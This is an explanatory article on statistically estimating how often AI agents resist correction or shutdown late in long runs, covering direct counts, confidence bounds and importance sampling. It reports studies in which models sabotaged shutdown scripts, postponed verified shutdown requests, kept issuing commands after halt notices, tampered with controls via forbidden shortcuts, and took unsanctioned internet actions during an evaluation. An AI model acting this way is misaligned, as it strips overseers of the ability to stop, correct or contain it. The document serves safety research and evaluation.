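# Estimating the Probability of Rare Corrigibility Failures Late in Long AI Agent Runs

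## The failure rate to be estimated

A corrigible AI system accepts correction, oversight and shutdown from the people responsible for it. An AI agent might stop on request in thousands of runs and resist in one. Developers would like to know how often such failures happen before they give an agent many long tasks. But long runs are expensive, and a rare failure may never occur in the number of runs developers can afford. They then have to estimate the rate from indirect evidence, which is easy to misread unless the rate is defined exactly.

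### Agents, tokens and trajectories

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software divides the logits by a number called the temperature, turns the results into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. The software then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. Because this drawing, called sampling, is random, the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

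An agent is a language model in a loop with tools such as a command line or a database. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on how agents manage long histories, describes a loop in which the model reasons over the conversation so far, calls a tool and observes the result. Each step goes back into the context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The surrounding program, or harness, runs the tools and decides what stays in the context. A trajectory, or run, is the full sequence of model outputs and environment responses from the start of a task to its end. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs average several hundred thousand tokens on two current benchmarks, one for writing software from scratch and one for training small models.

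### What counts as a failure

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out four conditions for corrigibility, which Thorstad restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a shorter version, in which a corrigible system cooperates when developers or users intervene to correct it.

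A corrigibility failure is an action by which an agent resists, evades or undermines legitimate correction, oversight or shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) ties corrigibility to changes that people request through designated channels, so ignoring a stop order that a stranger planted in a data file is not a corrigibility failure.

Refusing a shutdown request is the clearest case of a corrigibility failure. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recorded agent runs on software tasks at a chosen point, inserted a shutdown request and recorded what seven models did next. The models could check the request's digital signature. In one trial, Kimi K3 checked it and found that the request was genuine, but postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

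An agent can alter a shutdown script without receiving any request. For example, an agent with command-line access might find the script its operators would use to end its process and edit it so that it does nothing. ShutdownMod cannot detect this because its shutdown mechanism is outside the task. Biyani and colleagues suggest moving the mechanism into the task, where an agent could tamper with it.

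An agent may also keep working after an order to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had agents run a health check on a server and delivered a halt notice after their first or second command. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stopped in none of 40 runs and issued about two and a half further commands on average. They always acknowledged the notice when it arrived as a message in the conversation and never when it arrived in a command's output, but they kept going in both cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. The tasks were only a few commands long, so they illustrate this kind of failure but provide no evidence about its timing.

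All three are events at some point in a run. For estimation it is simpler to score the whole run: 1 if the trajectory contains at least one corrigibility failure, 0 if it contains none. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, define rare events this way, as a yes-or-no property of the complete output. The rule has to settle borderline cases in advance. Among the non-compliant responses in ShutdownMod's replays of real developers' sessions, 18.5% agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but selected the action for postponing. Leave those out and the rate falls by almost a fifth. (Whoever or whatever applies the rule, the judge, can also make mistakes, which is a separate problem.)

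The failure rate is the expected value of this score. Since the score is 0 or 1, the rate is the probability that a run drawn from a stated distribution of tasks and settings contains the failure. A late failure is one that first occurs in the last part of the trajectory.

### Three sources of chance

The outcome of a run depends on the tokens the model samples, the task it is given, and variation in the environment, such as a website being down, a test taking longer than usual, or a colleague sending a message. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) separates the model's policy, which maps the agent's information to actions, from a scenario generator, which supplies everything outside the policy, including tools, other parties and the environment's behaviour. A distribution over trajectories requires both. Yang and colleagues hold the prompt fixed, so the only remaining randomness is in the model's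 sampling.

The overall failure rate for a set of tasks is the average of the rates on each task, weighted by how often the task occurs. This average doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. An overall rate of 1 in 5,000 could mean a rate of 1 in 5,000 on every task, or 1 in 50 on one task in a hundred and zero on the rest.

The measured failure rate can depend more on the tasks and settings than on the model. In ShutdownMod, the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9% of stop requests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and with 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Without the trusted operator and the signature check, the Terminal-Bench figure was 47.5%. Anthropic's Fable 5 went from 0% to 23.0% under the same change. Each rate describes a model on particular tasks under particular settings, not its general tendency to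 resist shutdown. The rates are also per stop request, because Biyani and colleagues inserted one in every trial. If an agent ignores 1 stop request in 100, and its operators send one in every fiftieth run, about 1 run in 5,000 contains that failure.

A failure rate is therefore defined only for a specific target model (the model with its real decoding settings), environment and distribution of tasks. Changing any of these defines a different failure rate to estimate.

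### From steps to runs

Estimating the failure rate late in a run requires breaking it down by step. Let the hazard hₜ be the probability that the first failure happens at step t, given that none happened before. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same quantity to agents in episodes of up to 20 steps, where the event is an agent's first claim that ends the episode.

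A run of n steps stays free of failure only if it gets through step 1, with probability 1 − h₁, then through step 2, with probability 1 − h₂, and so on. Multiplying these gives the probability of a clean run, and the failure rate is whatever remains:

failure rate = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

The steps need not be independent, because each hazard is already conditional on a clean history. When all the hazards are tiny, the rate is nearly their sum. Each hₜ is an average over every clean history that could lead to step t. A hazard of 2 in a million may mean that every history has that same risk, or that one history in a thousand has a risk of 2 in a thousand and the rest have none.

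If the hazard were the same at every step, about a fifth of the failures would occur in the last fifth of the steps, and the end of a run would need no special attention. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant hazard for ordinary task failure, reasoning that a task is a series of steps, each of which could end the attempt. In later analyses, Ord and others interpreted the data as showing a hazard that falls as the task goes on.

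Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data behind those readings, success rates plotted against task length, cannot establish that the hazard falls. If every task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder than others, the average of their success curves drops steeply at first and slowly afterwards, as it would under a single declining hazard. Under some assumptions, researchers can distinguish the two cases by running the same task repeatedly. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. If the matching task is less than twice as long, the hazard rises. Zhao applied this test to run records from METR, an organisation that measures what agents can do. In the older of two data releases, the results for all five frontier models were evidence against a constant or falling hazard.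 In the newer release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained its human completion times. These results concern task failure, with length measured in human working time, and are not enough to draw conclusions about corrigibility.

### Why the chance may rise late

Biyani and colleagues come closest to a direct measurement for corrigibility, since they inserted stop requests at ten sampled positions in each recorded run. Their results differed across three task sets. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% at the earliest positions to 1.2% at the latest, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro it rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. In the developers' sessions, it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%. Non-compliance therefore rises late in some settings but not in others, at least for requests that agents refuse or ignore a few per cent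 of the time. Nobody has measured whether this holds for failures a hundred times rarer.

Sunk effort is one possible cause, since an agent may be more inclined to finish a task the more work it has done. In 14.4% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, the agent gave near-completion as its reason, and such responses became more frequent towards the end. This gives the conjecture only a little support, because Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason does not establish the underlying motivation, and they measure position by number of messages rather than work done.

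Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents' goals drift as context accumulates. They gave agents built on four 2024 models one goal in a stock-trading simulation, such as low emissions, then pressured them towards another, such as profit. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all four models drifted to some degree. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns already in the context. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test over 30 steps and found almost no drift in newer models. However, when the newer models took over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several of them continued its course, so a deviation in the context can outlast its original cause.

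In another test, which bears more directly on correction, Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to take up the new goal. They may have missed the change rather than resisted it, but either way the operator's correction had no effect. Menon and colleagues also note that agents that withstand drift may be less corrigible.

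Long runs also lose history through compaction. When the context fills up, the harness has a model summarize it, discards the original and continues from the summary. Salle and colleagues tracked three anti-cheating rules through repeated compaction in long programming runs. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real developers' sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

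When compaction removes a rule from an agent's context, the agent can go on to break it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as sending no email outside the company, and later a request that broke it. No model complied with the request while the rule was in context, but after one compaction the models complied in 30% of episodes. Rules in the system prompt survived because the harness did not summarise that part. The task closest to corrigibility, a request to disable audit logging, showed no increase in violations over 21 episodes. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that when the right move was to stop, agents working from a summary more often kept acting. Researchers have therefore measured the loss of rules and the resulting violations, but it is still a guess that the same loss makes an agent resist shutdown.

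### One run in 5,000

An invented case will serve as the common example from here on. An agent works on a task for 500 steps and writes 50,000 tokens, 100 per step. Somewhere on its machine is a script that lets its operators stop it, and the failure is disabling that script. Until step 400 there is no risk. At each of the last 100 steps the chance of a first failure is 2 in a million, so

failure rate = 1 − (1 − 0.000002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

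or about 1 failure in 5,000 runs, every one of them late. The sudden start at step 400 is sharper than anything in the measurements above. It makes the practical trouble easy to see, though: the agent writes 40,000 tokens in each run before anything can go wrong, and then almost always nothing does.

Estimating this rate differs from red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave. If a red team finds a prompt after which the agent disables the script, that proves the failure is possible and may show how to fix it. But, as Yang and colleagues point out, an input that elicits a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction. The testers picked the prompt because it worked. On ordinary tasks the rate might be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 5 billion. An operator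 with 10,000 runs a day would see two failures a day at the first rate and one in more than a thousand years at the second, but the transcript of the failure could look the same at either rate. Estimating the rate from that transcript also requires knowing how likely the target model was to produce that run, or others like it, without the testers' help.

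## What direct counts of failures can and cannot show

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run the target model many times on tasks drawn at random from the stated distribution, then divide the number of runs with a failure by the total. Statisticians call this direct sampling, or Monte Carlo estimation. The estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average if the whole exercise were repeated many times. The method also shows failures the target model itself produces, in roughly their real proportions. Its drawback is that estimating the rate of a rare failure takes a large number of runs.

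### How many runs a rare failure takes

Take the agent that disables its shutdown script in 1 run in 5,000. The chance that 1,000 runs all come out clean is

(1 − 0.0002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about four times in five the developer sees nothing. About 16% of the time exactly one run contains a failure, and the estimate is then 1 in 1,000, five times too high. With 1,000 runs no estimate between zero and 1 in 1,000 is possible, so the developer cannot get close to the true rate even with luck.

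A clean result does rule out high rates, though. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%, which is still 15 times the rate in the example. The 95% means that if the rate were 0.3% or more, 1,000 runs would all be clean at most one time in twenty. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%, because that probability would also depend on what the developer had reason to believe before the runs.

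Lowering the bound to 1 in 5,000 takes 15,000 runs without a failure, and the developer may well see a failure in that many runs. The chance that all 15,000 are clean is only 5% if the true rate is 1 in 5,000, and only 22% if it is 1 in 10,000. The developer has a good chance of establishing the bound only if the true rate is several times lower than the bound.

Measuring the rate takes far more runs than bounding it. The standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the truth, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the error relative to the rate:

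relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

Since np is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 runs, that takes 500,000 runs. At 50,000 tokens each, the agent would write 25 billion tokens, 20 billion of them before step 400, when there is no risk of failure. Runs stopped at step 400 would show no failures, however many there were, so shortening the runs that much would not help.

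All of this assumes independent runs on freshly drawn tasks. Suppose instead that failures occur on only one task in a hundred, at a rate of 1 in 50, which still averages 1 in 5,000 overall. If the developer picks 50 tasks and runs each 300 times, the total is still 15,000 runs, but most such sets of 50 contain no risky task. The runs then show no failures about 60% of the time instead of 5%, so the rule of three overstates how confident the developer can be in a failure-free result.

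The judge also makes errors. One that wrongly flags 1 clean run in 1,000 would raise five false alarms for every real failure in the example. Munirathinam had to discard a keyword rule for detecting whether an agent had acknowledged a halt notice, because it flagged one of 20 runs in which nobody had sent a notice. The rule looked for the word "recuse", which was part of the test account's name. When the judge finds no failures, missed failures matter more than false alarms, because the upper bound on the failure rate doubles if the judge catches only half of them.

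### Live tests of shutdown resistance

Most published counts come from experiments in which a model faces a shutdown while working on a task. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports an influential set of these experiments from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies whether people can keep AI under control. Each model worked on simple maths problems on a computer with a command line. Partway through, it received a warning that the machine would shut down. It could allow the shutdown and leave the problems unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs.

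Those prompts did not tell o3 to accept a shutdown. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that with an instruction to allow it, the counts fell to 12 in 100 for OpenAI's codex-mini, 7 for o3 and 1 for o4-mini, while models from Anthropic, Google and xAI allowed the shutdown every time. The rates rose again when Schlatter and colleagues made small changes to the set-up, and moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt had the largest effect. In one of these tests, codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs despite being told to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

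Palisade's researchers later extended the work to more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, reports sabotage rates of up to 97% for some models in those trials. In February 2026, Palisade described a version with a robot. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

Researchers dispute whether these counts reveal a tendency to resist shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models had received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that made finishing impossible, and did not know which took priority. The team built a similar environment with stricter scoring. Once the shutdown warning appeared, a model failed if it did anything other than immediately make the call that triggered the shutdown,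 even if it only saved results or looked at a file. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the prompt included an advance warning and an instruction to comply, it complied in 84%. When the prompt also stated that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000. It also complied in all of another 1,000 runs in which the team told it that it would be wiped and replaced. With the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

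BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication, used Palisade's code but scored the runs more loosely. o4-mini interfered with the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt, and in none with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. Palisade had measured 23.4% over 1,000 runs for the same model and condition. BlueDot attributes the gap to its small sample, but 23.4% lies just outside the replication's 95% interval of 8% to 22%, so something else may also have differed.

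DeepMind's result is good evidence against a strong and general drive for self-preservation in these models, but weaker evidence that they are safe to shut down. When DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts, so the zero result applies to one particular wording. A commenter on DeepMind's post objected, more basically, that a model that disables a script because the script blocks its task is already reasoning in the way that makes shutdown resistance a concern, and that an explicit order may merely outweigh that reasoning on this occasion. A DeepMind researcher replied that instruction-following and the needs of the immediate task were enough to explain the data.

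This disagreement matters less for counting failures than for applying the count to other settings, because a script disabled out of confusion is still disabled. If ambiguity is the cause, the failure rate in ordinary use depends on how often operators leave it unclear whether stopping takes priority over finishing, and the prompts in these experiments were not written to match that frequency. The figures for o4-mini alone range from zero to 23.4%.

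A low failure count is also weaker evidence if researchers tried many prompts and kept the one with the fewest failures, because some of that prompt's success may be luck. Fresh runs with the final prompt would remove that bias. A reader of Palisade's post rewrote the instructions to resemble the graded tasks that developers use to train reasoning models, and got no failures in 100 runs of o3, none in 100 of o4-mini and one in 100 of codex-mini. But the reader had revised the wording repeatedly while testing it on o4-mini and codex-mini, and advised caution about those two results.

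### More ordinary tasks

*The Law of Stop* notes that studies of this kind use stylised dilemmas, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that no real-world base rates exist. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to get closer to ordinary work. They built seven command-line tasks, each with an official way to finish and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In three of the tasks, the shortcut involved tampering with maintenance, cost or shutdown controls. Ten models each attempted eight variants of every task three times, or 168 runs per model.

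The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the official route raised the count from 4 of 210 runs to 37 of 210. A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the highest rates, with the official route blocked. They took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, so clearer instructions helped here too.

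An audit of the transcripts confirmed that the agent took a shortcut to complete the task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those it had tried the official route first. Failures of this kind require some earlier work to have gone wrong, which means they would tend to come later in a run. However, the tasks were short, so the results can't be used to estimate how the risk would grow over hundreds of steps.

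### What a published zero bounds

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut in their 168 runs. The table shows the rule-of-three upper bound on the failure rate for that result and for the shutdown tests with no failures. It also shows the chance of seeing no failures if the true rate were 1 in 5,000.

| Clean result | Runs | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Chance of this zero at 1 in 5,000 |
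|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, clarified prompt (Google DeepMind) | 1,000 | 0.3% | 82% |
| o3 and o4-mini, clarified prompt, each (Google DeepMind) | 500 | 0.6% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, each (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) | 168 | 1.8% | 97% |
| o4-mini, clarified prompt (BlueDot) | 100 | 3% | 98% |

None of these results can distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in 5,000 runs. They were not meant to, and the DeepMind team says that a large enough sample might well contain some failures.

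For shutdown in particular, the bound on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 is about 5.5% rather than 1.8%, because only 54 runs per model tested shutdown controls with the shortcut forbidden. Only three of the seven tasks involved such controls, and two of the eight variants permitted the shortcut. The bound also applies only to the average over the tested combinations of task and variant. Each combination had three runs, so a model that took the shortcut half the time in one combination would still have a one in eight chance of avoiding it in all three runs.

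A standard error can make an observed rate of zero look more certain than it is. BlueDot reports a bypass rate of 0.0 with a standard error of 0.0. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero whenever the count is zero, however many runs there were, because it uses the observed rate in place of the true one. An interval suited to small counts avoids this problem. Munirathinam uses exact two-sided intervals, which leave 2.5% on each side rather than 5% on one, so the upper limit after n runs without a failure is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. With 20 runs per model, the interval for GPT-4o-mini's stopping rate of zero extends up to 17%, and the interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of 80% is 56% to 94%.

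Rounding can also hide failures. If a system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, gives a rate of 0.0%, the reader needs to know how many runs it is based on, because a rate of 1 in 5,000 is 0.02%, which rounds to 0.0%.

Sometimes a mechanism's code is better evidence of its reliability than a count of its failures. Munirathinam also tested an interceptor, a piece of code in the harness that ends the agent's loop as soon as a halt notice appears in a tool's output. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, whereas the agents stopped on their own in 28 of 120. Taken alone, 120 successes would still allow a failure rate of 2.5%. But anyone can read the code and see why the loop has to end, at least for an agent that runs inside it. Nobody can yet read a language model's weights that way, so we have to rely much more on the count when judging the agent's own behaviour.

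### A count from an incident

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a related failure during a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agents were exceeding the limits of their task rather than resisting correction or shutdown, so these figures are not a corrigibility failure rate, but they show that small counts need careful interpretation.

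The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, since one run can contain several. The resulting failure rate of 8.2% is an average over very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs between them.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity. If one early run makes later failures more likely, the ten runs may amount to only a few independent events. An ordinary confidence interval assumes the runs are independent, so it would be too narrow.

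The settings also differ from those in which people normally use these models. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The prompts did not tell the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

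### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Short answers take little compute to generate, so failures in them can be counted on a much larger scale. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained by their developers to refuse them, and did not use any tricks to get round the refusal. They first took one answer per request by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1. A separate model, trained as a judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

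| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. The chance that any one answer is harmful may be tiny. A request that the model answers harmfully 1 time in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being included, and it then counts as much as one that the model answers harmfully half the time. Part of the increase from 1.6% may also come from the change in decoding. The 1.6% was measured with greedy decoding, which gives essentially the same answer every time and so cannot reveal a rare one, even when repeated. It is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate at temperature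 1.

With 10,000 attempts per request, the right-hand column is also very sensitive to errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a request that the model always refused would still have a 63% chance of being counted in the harmful share. But such errors can't easily account for the largest increases, and for those models a single harmless answer is very weak evidence of what the model will do over thousands of attempts. The models' safety ranking can also change with the number of samples. Angell and colleagues found that a Llama model looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at small numbers of samples but less safe after about 1,000 samples per request.

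These are short replies to harmful requests, and no one has published a comparable count for corrigibility failures in long agent runs. The same arithmetic applies to those runs, but the rates can't be carried over. If an agent disables its script once in 5,000 runs of a task, 10,000 runs would have an 86% chance of containing at least one failure and would yield about two on average. Those runs would use 500 million tokens for that one task.

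## Importance sampling over a whole trajectory

If an agent fails in 1 of every 5,000 runs, a developer who counts failures directly needs about 5,000 runs to see one. Importance sampling reduces that number by running an altered version of the agent, called the proposal, which fails far more often than the target model. The developer then counts each failure as one divided by how many times more likely the alteration made that run.

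### The estimator

Let p(x) be the probability that the target model produces run x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal produces it. Let f(x) be 1 if the run contains the failure and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is the sum of p(x)f(x) over every possible run. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

failure rate = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

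The right-hand side is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) when the runs come from the proposal. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight, w(x). So the developer samples n runs from the proposal, multiplies each score by the run's weight and takes the average:

estimate = (1/n) × [w(x₁)f(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)f(xₙ)]

Suppose the agent disables the shutdown script in half the runs sampled from a proposal. Since the true rate is 0.0002, the weights of those failures must average 0.0004. Runs without a failure add nothing to the sum, but they count towards n.

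The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every failure that the target model can, which is the condition Yang and colleagues give. Angell and colleagues require more: the proposal must be able to produce every output of the target model, failure or not. The weaker condition is enough here because runs without a failure contribute zero to the estimate. If the proposal can never produce some kind of failure, the estimate leaves that kind out no matter how many runs the developer samples.

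### Why the environment drops out

The probability of an agent's run is a long product. It starts with the probability of the task. After that it alternates between the probability of each model output, given the context at that point, and the probability of each environment response, given everything that has happened so far. Nobody knows the probability that a website will be down or that a test will take forty seconds. But if the environment responds to the same history in the same way whichever model is acting, those factors are identical in p(x) and q(x), and they cancel:

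w(x) = product over all model tokens of p(token | context) / q(token | context)

The proposal may still get very different responses, since an agent that tries more forbidden commands, for instance, will get more permission errors. The cancellation still holds, because it only requires the response to a *given* history to be equally likely under both models.

Angell and colleagues write down the same cancellation for conversations, with a simulated user as the environment. They left the conversation case to future work and tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. The algebra also holds for agents, but their experiments provide no evidence that importance sampling works well for them.

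Computing the weight means scoring every token in the run under both models. Scoring a short output takes less work than generating it; Yang and colleagues count 50 passes through a model to generate a 50-token output and one to score it. But the developer has to score each token in the context from which the model sampled it. If the harness compacted the history at step 300, later tokens depend on the summary. If the proposal generated that summary, the summary's tokens also belong in the product.

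### What breaks the cancellation

Before acting, many models write out reasoning that the user never sees. The weight should include these reasoning tokens even when the judge looks only at the agent's actions, as it does in Angell and colleagues' formula for reasoning models. If the developer leaves them out, the calculation estimates the failure rate of a hybrid that reasons like the proposal and acts like the target model. That hybrid could fail far more often than the target, because an agent may well decide during its reasoning to disable the script and then just carry out the plan. A developer cannot compute the weight if the service they use to access the model withholds the reasoning or the token probabilities.

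Small errors in the probabilities also add up. If each token's log probability is off by 0.0001 in the same direction, the errors sum to 5 over 50,000 tokens, and the weight is wrong by a factor of about 150.

Truncated sampling causes a different problem. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities, so the weight must use the rescaled values. If the target model truncates and the proposal picks a token outside the target's set, the run's weight is zero because the target could never have produced it. If the proposal has a one in a thousand chance of picking such a token at each step, the chance of avoiding them for 50,000 tokens is about 2 in 10²², so nearly every run is wasted.

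The reverse case, where the proposal truncates more tightly than the target, is worse. The proposal can never produce some of the target's failures, so the estimate comes out too low, and nothing in the samples reveals the error. Restricting the proposal at each step to exactly the tokens the target allows solves both problems, but the developer then has to run both models side by side.

Live systems can break the assumption that the environment responds to both models in the same way. A slower proposal may time out where the target model would not. A monitor that reads internal activations may react to the proposal's alteration even when the text is the same. Runs can also affect one another, as they did in AISI's July evaluation. If a proposal's runs leave accounts or instructions behind, later runs start in an environment that the target model would rarely have created. Resetting a sandboxed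 copy of the environment before every run prevents this interaction, but the resulting estimate is of the failure rate in the copy rather than in the live system.

### Scarce failures and uneven weights

Yang and colleagues split the estimator's variance in a way that shows what a good proposal has to do. Let r be the proposal's own failure rate. Let V be the unevenness of the weights among its failures, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean. Then

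(relative standard error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + V/r]

The term (1 − r)/r comes from the scarcity of failures and is the error of a direct count at rate r. The term V/r comes from variation in the weights. If every failure had the same weight, V would be zero, and a proposal that failed half the time would give a relative error of 10% after 100 runs, compared with 500,000 runs for a direct count. If V were 9, the same proposal would need 1,900 runs.

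Improving one term can easily worsen the other. Altering the model more strongly raises r, but it also tends to push the agent towards a few kinds of failure. Those failures get tiny weights and other kinds get huge ones, so V grows.

The ideal proposal is the target model conditioned on failure. It produces only failures, in the same relative proportions as the target does, so both terms vanish. Every run has a weight of exactly 0.0002, so a single run gives the right answer. But building this proposal requires knowing the answer already. At each step, it would have to multiply the probability of every candidate token by the chance that the run eventually fails after that token, then divide by the chance of failure before the token so that the probabilities add up to 1. Before the first token, the chance of eventual failure is the failure rate. Computing these chances means summing over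 all possible continuations, and Yang and colleagues point out that GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, already has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of ten tokens.

We can still learn from the ideal proposal in the running example. If all histories are equally risky until step 400, the ideal proposal behaves exactly like the target model for the first 40,000 tokens, so a practical proposal gains nothing by departing from the target model before then.

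### How many runs are enough

The variance formula is exact, but the developer does not know V. Theorists have tried to express the number of samples needed in terms of how far the proposal is from the target, usually measured by the KL divergence. The KL divergence of P from Q is the average of ln[P(x)/Q(x)] when x is drawn from P. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

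*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that about exp(D) samples are necessary and sufficient to estimate the probability of a rare failure with small relative error. Here D is the KL divergence of the target model's distribution, conditioned on failure, from the proposal.

Two easy cases show that this makes sense. If the proposal is the target model itself, every ratio is 1/0.0002, so D = ln 5,000 ≈ 8.5 and exp(D) is 5,000, the number of runs in which a direct count would expect one failure. For the ideal proposal, D is zero and one run is enough. Every nat in between divides the required number of runs by about 2.7. (These are orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate takes a good deal more than exp(D) runs, just as an accurate direct count takes far more than 5,000.)

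Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the proposal's failure rate is at least exp(−D), so a proposal with D = 2 must fail in at least 13.5% of its runs. A high failure rate does not guarantee a small D, because the proposal's failures may be distributed very differently from the original agent's.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule holds when the log ratio is close to its average for nearly all of the target's failures. Beh and colleagues replace this with an exact condition for the limit as events become rarer. The estimate converges if and only if, for nearly all failures drawn from the *target* model, the importance weight divided by the true failure rate is negligible compared with n. This condition is strict because it covers even failures that the proposal rarely or never produces.

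Other work uses the expected squared weight under the proposal, written ρ. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) bounds the mean squared error by 4ρ/n for a slightly different estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights. It also shows that ρ is at least the exponential of the KL divergence of the target from the proposal. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reports that, as the two distributions move apart, performance differs sharply depending on whether the sample size grows faster or slower than ρ.

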